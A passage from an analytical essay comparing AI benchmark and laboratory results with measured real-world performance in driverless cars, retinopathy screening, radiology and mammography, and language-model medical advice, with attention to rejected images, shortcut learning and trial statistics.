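Whether Tesla counted supervised miles matters only if supervised and driverless miles provide different evidence. Waymo says they do in its tenth "lesson", which states that billions of miles in simulation or under human supervision cannot replace driving with nobody in the car. It also calls improving a driver aid until it becomes a driverless car a "false summit". These claims suit Waymo's interests, since it has the most driverless miles and competes with Tesla, which started from a driver aid.

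There is good reason to think it is at least partly true. A careful supervisor takes over before anything bad happens, so engineers see the takeover but have to estimate what the car would have done next. The mistake that ended Cruise's service was the software's decision to pull over after a collision. A safety driver would almost certainly have kept the car where it was and got out to look, so that decision would not have mattered.

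The freeway incidents also seem to support Waymo's view. The company had driven autonomously on freeways for years before it took passengers there, and it runs tens of billions of miles in simulation, yet the construction-zone problem became serious enough for a recall only after the service opened. But opening the service probably also meant many more freeway miles, and more supervised miles might have exposed the same problem far more safely. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require Waymo to publish how often its supervisors had stopped cars from entering closures.

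Tesla's experience counts against the stronger version of the "false summit" claim. It developed its system from a driver aid and uses cameras without lidar, yet it has reached driverless commercial service. But a year after launching with safety staff, it had only about 20 unsupervised cars, and Musk said that expansion was waiting for better software. This fits the idea that a supervised car is much further from driverless operation than it looks, though a cautious company might also have expanded slowly with software that was already good enough.

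Few companies have got even that far. The California Assembly paper lists 36 with a permit to test with a driver and six with a permit to test without a driver. Some of the 36 may be short of money or not want a driverless service, so these numbers do not measure how hard it is to move from one kind of testing to the other. They are still useful alongside the famous cases because they include the other companies, most of which rarely appear in the news.

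Under rules California approved in April 2026, a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A car that drives 50,000 miles without a serious failure could still average one every 17,000 miles or so. In the areas where Waymo drives, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. The required testing can therefore catch a badly flawed car, but it cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Regulators must rely on evidence from after the service opens to judge that, which is a strong reason to let a new fleet grow slowly and to make its owner report near misses as well as crashes.

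## Eye screening: Google's retinopathy system in Thailand and India

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is one of the few medical AI systems with a published record of routine use like Waymo's. Between 2016 and 2025, researchers tested it on stored photographs, in Thai clinics and in everyday use in southern India. Its accuracy in real clinics was close to its accuracy on stored photographs, but many patients left without a usable answer. In 2020, before that accuracy was known, the press reported that the system had done well in the laboratory and badly in clinics.

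### How screening works

High blood sugar damages the tiny vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, until they leak or bleed. Doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Fluid can also collect at the centre of the retina, which is called macular oedema. *Sight-threatening disease* means severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years, and that laser treatment and injections greatly reduce the risk.

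Health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes at regular intervals. A trained grader looks at the photographs and refers anyone with moderate or worse disease to an eye specialist. Thailand has too few graders and specialists for this. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) reported that the country had 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. In 2013 the health ministry set a target of screening at least 60% of these patients, but it had screened fewer than half each year.

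A screening test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. A test that flags 90 of the 100 and clears 855 of the other 900 has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

Developers can usually trade missed cases for false alarms. Google's network gives each photograph a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the presence of disease, and the developers choose the threshold above which the system flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms.

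### Tests on stored photographs

Varun Gulshan, Lily Peng and colleagues at Google trained the first version on 128,175 photographs of patients in the United States and India. Fortune (2016) reported that 54 American ophthalmologists had graded the photographs, with at least three looking at each one and up to seven at the difficult ones.

The team then tested the network on two sets of photographs it had not been trained on. On 9,963 photographs from the United States, a low threshold gave a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4% for disease that needed a referral. A higher threshold gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%. Results were about the same on 1,748 photographs from France.

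Raumviboonsuk and colleagues tested a later version of the system on photographs from Thailand's screening programme. They collected 29,943 photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 of the country's health regions, taken with many kinds of camera. They compared the system with 13 of the programme's graders, who included ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians. On the 25,326 gradable photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 97% for moderate or worse retinopathy, against 74% for the graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. Sensitivity ranged from 41% to 95% between individual graders, while the system's ranged from 89% to 99% between regions.

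The absolute figures probably slightly overstate the performance of both the system and the grader. When the two agreed, the researchers mostly took that grade as correct and had specialists check only a sample, so some cases that both had missed would have counted as healthy. This can't explain the gap of 23 percentage points between the system and the grader.

More importantly, the researchers excluded 4,595 photographs, about 15% of the total, because the system, the grader or both rated them too poor to grade. They had assumed that 20% would be ungradable when they calculated how many patients they needed. Excluding these photographs is reasonable when comparing two readers, but a clinic still has to decide what to do with patients whose photographs can't be graded.

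### Eleven clinics in Thailand

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied how clinics used the system. Over eight months, the Google team regularly visited 11 clinics in two Thai provinces, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses.

Before the system arrived, most nurses felt able to tell whether a retina looked abnormal, but not how serious the damage was. They emailed normal-looking photographs to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and results typically took another week or two. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported a total wait of up to 10 weeks. The new system could in principle return a result in under 10 minutes.

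The system gave no result for more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because Google had designed it to reject those below a certain quality. Many nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour in poorly lit rooms. Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean a long trip and lost wages. The referrals frustrated nurses when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph, and some spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs.

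Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the system processed photographs on remote servers. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

The nurses weren't always right about the rejected photographs. In the 2018 study, specialists reviewed a sample of photographs on which the system and a grader disagreed about quality, and they agreed with the system 71.5% of the time. But a nurse who thinks a photograph is readable can still send it to someone else to review. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Google's researchers changed the rules during the study so that an eye specialist looked at each rejected photograph, along with the patient's records, before any patient had to travel.

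The field study also found benefits. Nurses could tell patients about positive results immediately and refer them sooner, and one nurse used the system to screen 1,000 patients on her own. The headlines focused on the problems the study found. A typical one, from Engadget, was *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

### Accuracy in the same programme

Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a separate study of the system's accuracy, almost certainly the one Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues published in 2022 as *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*. That study screened patients at nine Thai primary-care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The good results that seemed to counter the bad press therefore came from patients screened before the stories appeared.

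The study analysed 7,651 patients. The system gave its results immediately, and a regional retina specialist then read every photograph as a safety measure. For sight-threatening disease, the system had an accuracy of 94.7%, a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists had almost the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 84.8%. The system's lead was smaller than in 2018, which is unsurprising because it was now being compared with retina specialists instead of the programme's ordinary graders.

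At the same clinics, the system still rejected between 8% and 39% of photographs, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. The range probably reflects differences between sites. In all, 31.5% of patients in the study were referred, for disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable photograph.

Having a specialist check every photograph protected patients, but it meant that the study could measure how often the system was right and not how patients would have fared with the system alone. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the study, pointed out that Thailand's ordinary graders are not retina specialists, so a cheaper arrangement in which they did the checking might not be as accurate.

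### Routine use in southern India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, which runs eye clinics across the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, began working with Google in 2018. The system had screened about 600,000 patients there by the time Brant and colleagues studied its results. Most of the researchers worked for Aravind, Google or Google's sister company Verily. They took a random sample roughly every three months from January 2019 to July 2023, for a total of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, with one photograph each. Three American ophthalmologists graded every photograph.

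Among readable photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy. Only about half of the patients it placed in those two stages belonged there, which is common when a disease is rare. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so all 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease would have received one. Among patients with any sight-threatening disease, including macular oedema, 3.7% would not have been referred.

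The researchers estimate that the system has led to the referral of at least 22,200 patients with severe or proliferative disease since 2019, assuming that it missed nobody. The sample contained 146 such cases and no misses, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 2%, or about 450 of 22,200 patients. The sample also left out photographs on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree. These were presumably harder to grade, so the accuracy figures may be slightly too high. Even so, this is unusually good evidence, because the sample came from four and a half years of routine work at clinics that were not chosen for being easy.

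The system rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, almost the same share as in the Thai clinics. The ophthalmologists found 13.1% ungradable. About a third of photographs of people over 60 were ungradable, compared with 15% for younger patients, perhaps because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that do not open fully. Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and then use drops to widen the pupil.

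Google set a high threshold for photograph quality to protect the accuracy of the grades, which partly explains these rejection rates. A sensitivity figure means little without the share of photographs the system graded, just as Watson's score means little without the share of clues it chose to answer.

| Test, for sight-threatening disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
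| Stored Thai photographs (2018) | 92.7% | 97.6% | about 15%, by the system, the grader or both |
| Nine Thai sites (2022) | 91.4% | 95.4% | 8–39% |
| 45 Indian sites (2025) | 95.9% | 94.9% | about 21% |

The system was about as accurate in the clinics as it had been on archived photographs. The news stories correctly reported that it often failed to help the patient being screened, but readers would be wrong to conclude that it misread the photographs.

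Better cameras can help a lot. Drinkwater, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested Google's system on 188 photographs taken with an automated camera in remote Western Australia. The system rejected only four photographs and caught all 39 cases that needed a referral. Two rival systems rejected nine and 24 of the same photographs, so the software matters as well as the camera. With only 39 cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 91%.

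Other companies' products have not always performed as well in new settings. Retinal Physician describes a test of seven anonymous systems on photographs of American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The record of Google's system is therefore weak evidence of how well another product will work in a place where nobody has tested it.

### What rejected photographs do to sensitivity

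Suppose 1,000 people with sight-threatening disease come for screening, and the system has a sensitivity of 95% on photographs it can read. If it rejects a fifth of their photographs, it reads those of the remaining 800 people and flags 760 of them. Whether the other 200 are diagnosed depends on whether they go to the specialist.

If r is the share of patients with rejected photographs, s the sensitivity on readable ones and a the share of rejected patients who attend, the share of disease found is

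(1 − r) × s + r × a.

This assumes that the specialist misses nothing.

| Rejected patients who see a specialist | Disease found, out of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| All | 960 |
| Half | 860 |
| 36% | 832 |
| 18% | 796 |
| None | 760 |

If every patient whose photograph is rejected sees a specialist, rejecting photographs slightly improves detection, although those patients have to make another trip and specialists have more people to see. If half of them don't go, a sensitivity of 95% falls to 86%.

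The 36% and 18% in the table are attendance rates measured in a trial in Tanzania, which the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) described in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). The trial covered 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those whose retinopathy needed a referral, 35.9% of the group with AI-supported screening saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the group with standard screening. The AI group also received counselling immediately, according to LSHTM's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, which may explain part of the difference. The trial may not have used Google's system, and attendance in Thailand or India may be higher.

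Patients the system flags also have to attend their appointments. If 35.9% of both groups in the example did so, only about 345 of the 1,000 would reach a specialist. Raising the system's sensitivity from 95% to 100% would add 14 people, while raising attendance from the lower Tanzanian rate to the higher one would add about 170. Where most patients miss their appointments, a quick answer, someone to explain it and a nearby clinic help far more than further gains in accuracy.

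The rule for rejected photographs also affects how many patients have to travel. In the Indian sample, the system rejected 947 photographs as unreadable for retinopathy grading, and the ophthalmologists rejected 596, so the ophthalmologists could read at least 351 that the system could not. If someone had checked the rejected photographs first, as the Thai clinics began to do, more than a third might not have led to a trip.

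### Current use and the effect on blindness

In October 2024 Google licensed the system to Forus Health and AuroLab in India and to Perceptra in Thailand. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* gives a target of six million free screenings over ten years. Google Research counted more than one million screenings so far in 2026, with partners in India, Thailand and Australia.

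This deployment is real but small relative to the need. Google plans about one million of the free screenings for Thailand, or 100,000 a year, in a country where roughly 4.5 million people have diabetes. England's programme, which relies on human graders, screens about 2.2 million people a year. In the United States, the FDA has cleared three systems for detecting retinopathy, and Google's is not among them.

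Nobody has shown how much blindness the system has prevented. The 22,200 referrals in India include people whose disease would have been found without it, because an ophthalmologist examined every patient at Aravind's hospitals and reviewed each case remotely at its smaller vision centres. The system probably made the most difference at the diabetes clinics, where patients had a photograph and an AI grade but no full eye examination. Some of the people it referred may never have followed up, and Yuan and Lee point out that in poorer countries those who do may find no treatment available.

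England's experience is a reason for optimism. Its screening programme began in 2003, and by 2009–10 diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. But England had people to grade the photographs, a system for calling patients back and hospitals that could treat them, and diabetes care was probably improving at the same time. To measure what Google's system adds, researchers would have to follow patients for several years at clinics that use it and at similar clinics that don't, and compare how many lose their sight.

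## Radiology: Hinton's forecast and AI in mammography

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind Google's retinopathy system, would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, according to the podcast Data Skeptic, but many retellings omit this. The forecast was therefore due in 2021, or in 2026 at the latest.

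The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about a task, that software would read scans better than people do, from his advice about a job. The advice made sense only if radiologists mostly read scans, hospitals could legally let software read them alone, and the number of scans did not grow much. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction but not to judge any of these conditions.

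### CheXNet's narrow win

A year later, the prediction seemed to be coming true early. In *CheXNet*, a Stanford team (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) presented a neural network that they said could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. They trained it on about 98,600 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had labelled these images by searching the radiologists' reports for disease names.

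The test used 420 X-rays and four Stanford radiologists. The researchers had no laboratory results to establish who really had pneumonia, so they scored each reader, human or machine, by comparing its answers with every other reader's. The measure was the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of a reader's pneumonia calls are right, and how many of the pneumonia cases the reader catches. A reader with 40% on the first and 50% on the second scores

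2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so the lead was only just distinguishable from chance. The radiologists' scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.442, and the best radiologist beat the network. Four radiologists from one university are too few to represent the profession, and a slightly different group could have reversed the result.

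Neither side could see the patient's history or a side view of the chest, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the side view. These limits kept the comparison even but made it less like a radiologist's work. The test also used the other readers' opinions as the right answers, so the score measured agreement among readers rather than whether anyone had found pneumonia.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

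Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

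| Hospitals that supplied the training images | Score on new images from the same hospitals | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Three of the five drops were too large to attribute to chance. The other two were in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the researchers could easily have missed a real decline.

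The 0.931, the highest score in the table, greatly overstates how well the network detected pneumonia. The same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scores 0.861 on the combined set.

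A network could easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, but most parts of an image were enough by themselves.

To check whether this mattered, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the score rose to 0.899 on images from the original two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

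Labelling differences may explain some of the drops in the table, because Mount Sinai's labels included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Those differences don't easily explain why the network trained on equal pneumonia rates showed almost no drop in Indiana.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found a similar weakness in networks for detecting COVID-19. The networks seemed accurate until the researchers tested them on images from new hospitals. They also warned that a good result at a second hospital does not prove that a network is detecting the disease itself. Zech and colleagues give a possible example involving collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that learned to detect the tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss untreated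 patients in the emergency department.

### The forecast after five years

Hinton's first date passed in 2021. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues, 2022) tested a commercial AI product on part of the exam that British radiologists must pass to qualify. Candidates have 35 minutes to read 30 X-rays and must get 27 right. The researchers used ten mock exams and recruited 26 radiologists who had passed the real one within the previous year.

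The product could not interpret 41 of the 300 images. With those left out, it averaged 79.5% and passed two of the ten exams, while the average radiologist scored 84.8% and passed four. Marking the 41 images as wrong, as an examiner would if a human left them blank, cut its score to 68.7%.

The product caught roughly 84% of abnormalities, about the same as the radiologists. But it flagged 25% of normal images as abnormal, compared with 13% for the radiologists. On 20 images that most radiologists got wrong, it was right about half the time, so it could still have been useful as a second opinion.

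Shelmerdine and colleagues picked this product because it was the only one on sale that could read both chest and bone X-rays. A specialised system might have done better on either type. The result is good evidence that a radiologist could not yet hand over a mixed set of X-rays to AI in 2022, but weaker evidence about how well the best deep learning systems could read any single kind of scan.

### How rare diseases multiply false alarms

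About half the X-rays in those exams were abnormal, which hides much of the problem with false alarms. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. If 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct.

Now suppose the same system screens 10,000 people, of whom 0.5% are ill. It flags 45 of the 50 ill people and 995 of the 9,950 healthy ones. Only 45 of its 1,040 alarms are real, or about 4%. In general, if p is the share of patients who are ill, the share of alarms that are real is

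sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Zech and colleagues set the network trained at NIH to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. Of the X-rays it flagged, 40% showed pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.5% did at NIH. Even the 40% is unimpressive, since 34% of all the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia.

Nine years after CheXNet, one of its creators, Curtis Langlotz, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow down radiologists, who must check every finding to work out which are false.

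### An earlier failure in breast screening

Breast screening resembles the second example, because only about five to eight women in every 1,000 screened turn out to have cancer. It had already been through one wave of promising software, which Mousa describes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) more accurately with computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots. The FDA approved it in 1998. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, began paying extra for it in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

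A study of 43 mammography clinics between 1998 and 2002 included seven that adopted computer-aided detection software. After adopting it, doctors at those seven clinics performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software in 2018.

Part of the trouble was how people reacted to the software. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found about half the cancers, while another group reading the same films without the marks found 68%. Many readers seemed to treat an unmarked film as free of cancer, which testing the software by itself could not have revealed.

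Test results can be a poor guide to how human readers perform with real patients, too. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a standard test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on real patients. A study that small could have missed a modest link, but the finding still casts some doubt on using contests against radiologists to predict performance in a clinic.

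### From stored mammograms to a randomised trial

Deep learning gave mammography software a second chance. Older programs looked for features that engineers had specified, such as the shape of a lump, whereas the new ones learned from examples which features mattered. By 2020, several research groups had found that AI could read stored mammograms at least as accurately as radiologists. But *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* points out that many of these tests used collections in which cancer was far more common than in routine screening.

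Later researchers used more realistic collections of examinations. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers 17 years of Norwegian screening. The 3% of examinations that the AI rated most suspicious contained 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at the time. They also contained 19% of the *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. About one in six examinations in this group involved cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 overall and about one in 1,000 in the 70% rated least suspicious.

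Such software could help a clinic decide which mammograms need the most attention, even if it is not reliable enough to make a diagnosis. But stored images can't show what radiologists will do when they see the AI's rating, so researchers needed a trial to find out.

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two.

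About 90% of the AI group's mammograms went to one reader and the rest to two, for an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. That is 45% fewer readings, close to the 44% reduction the trial reported. Femtech Insider, citing figures from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reported that 29% more cancers were detected in the AI group. An earlier analysis had found a smaller increase, from 5.1 to 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women, with false alarms at 1.5% in both groups.

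Results from other countries support the same conclusion. The figures below, including the early Swedish ones, come from the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

| Country | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI → with AI | False alarms or recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden (early results) | 5.1 → 6.1 | False alarms 1.5% in both groups |
| Denmark | 7.0 → 8.2 | False alarms 2.4% → 1.6% |
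| Germany | 5.7 → 6.7 | Women recalled 3.8% → 3.7% |

Only the Swedish women were randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the Danish and German improvements.

### What MASAI's final result means

Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are more likely to be dangerous. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

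MASAI was a *non-inferiority trial*: it tested whether the new method was not much worse than the old one, which is a sensible question when the new method saves a lot of work. The researchers had decided in advance that "not much worse" meant an interval-cancer rate less than 20% higher. The top of the confidence interval was 18% higher, so AI-supported screening passed, but it would have failed with a limit of 15%.

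The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Its results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, or from 62 fewer to 32 more per 100,000 women screened. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Even so, Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported that AI "achieved a 12% reduction", and ScreenPoint used the same figure.

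The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a difference that chance would rarely produce, and specificity was 98.5% in both. These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of about 76. However, only about 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group in the following two years.

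The next screening round would probably have caught some of the other 65 or so cancers, and finding those early may help the patient. Others may have been harmless. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they started, which are more often harmless. But the results don't show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm, or whether fewer women will die.

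A health service that already uses two readers has good reason to adopt the system, because it saves a lot of work and the evidence rules out a big increase in missed cancers. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove.

### Radiologists' jobs and pay in 2026

Hinton's advice has held up much worse than his prediction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job openings, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, the radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

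Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the previous year, according to a survey by the medical site Medscape cited in AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. Their pay was the third-highest of any specialty in the survey. A separate survey by the doctors' network Doximity found a 6.6% increase.

Pay and unfilled jobs are better evidence of current demand for radiologists than the number working. American radiologists spend five or six years in specialist training, so the number working today depends largely on how many students chose the field years ago. In 2026, employers are competing for too few radiologists. If medical schools and students had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would be considerably worse.

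### Why demand held up

Most radiology software is narrow, which is part of the reason it did not take over the reading of scans. Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models with FDA clearance in 2025, but a typical one looks for a single problem in one type of image. Tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer made up about 60% of the models, though those conditions account for a minority of American scans. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at just one hospital. Testing at a single hospital would not have exposed CheXNet's weakness.

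Rules and insurance also keep a doctor involved. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA demands much more evidence for software that works alone, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover it because one fault could harm thousands of patients. According to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), payment rules determine which tools spread, and hospitals are buying AI to cope with the shortage of radiologists, not to replace them. These claims come from a company that sells market data, but they fit the other evidence.

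These obstacles explain why radiologists still read the scans, but hospitals want more radiologists mainly because scanning has grown. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more people had insurance. Cheaper or faster scanning also creates demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and nobody lost a job. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

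Reading scans is also only part of the job. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that reading took 36% of radiologists' time, and they spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the reading time, it would save 18% of the total. A 25% rise in scans would more than cancel that out if the other work grew in proportion (0.82 × 1.25 ≈ 1.03). But the 36% figure is old and covers only hospital staff. Many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so better software would threaten their jobs much more directly.

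Gans argues that because radiology is still healthy as a profession, AI is unlikely to displace people in other jobs. This seems too optimistic. One investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024, so the past decade mostly shows what happens while the software is narrow and the law requires a doctor. Broader AI models could replace the narrow software fairly soon, and many occupations have never had a law requiring a human to do the work.

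### Hinton's later view

In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

A year later, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton more bluntly called his forecast "a bad prediction". He had not considered that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the profession on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a radiology job that only involved interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists advising on a few difficult ones, but he no longer claims to know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

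He has also said that he underestimated the time needed by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Tripling the original five years moves the date to about 2031.

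## Language models: exam and coding scores against measured work

A typical radiology program looks for one problem in one kind of scan, but a language model will attempt almost any question. Developers therefore publish scores on many kinds of tests, including professional exams and programming problems. Some of these tests, such as passing a medical exam or fixing a bug in real software, seem very similar to the job itself. Researchers have since measured how much these models help people judge symptoms and write software, and how well they do a research group's everyday work.

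### Medical exams and the Oxford trial

The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, uses multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, which has a pass mark of about 60%. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.2% in late 2022, and its successor scored 86.5% a few months later. People with medical training write the questions, and each one describes a patient in a paragraph, includes the relevant details and lists the possible answers.

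Patients don't describe themselves that way. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when ordinary people describe the symptoms. They gave 1,298 people in Britain scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had prepared, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

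| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | About 47% | About the same as with a model |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one, and they were worse at naming the condition. Even when the models had the whole scenario, they were much worse at choosing an action than at diagnosis, although the action matters more to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance.

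Information was lost in both directions between users and models. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, well below the models' rate when tested alone, partly because users left out details. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, wrote that the stomach pains were severe and seemed to follow takeaway meals, but did not say where the pain was. Command R+ suggested indigestion. The models could also respond very differently to similar messages. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, the models told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

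The rest of the loss came after the model had replied. Conversations often mentioned several possible conditions, and users were bad at telling which one was right. Exams test neither this step nor the conversation leading up to it. For GPT-4o, roughly half of the drop from the model's score alone to the users' score came before it had named a relevant condition, and half came afterwards.

The researchers also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants, using a second language model to play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results poorly predicted where real people would fail.

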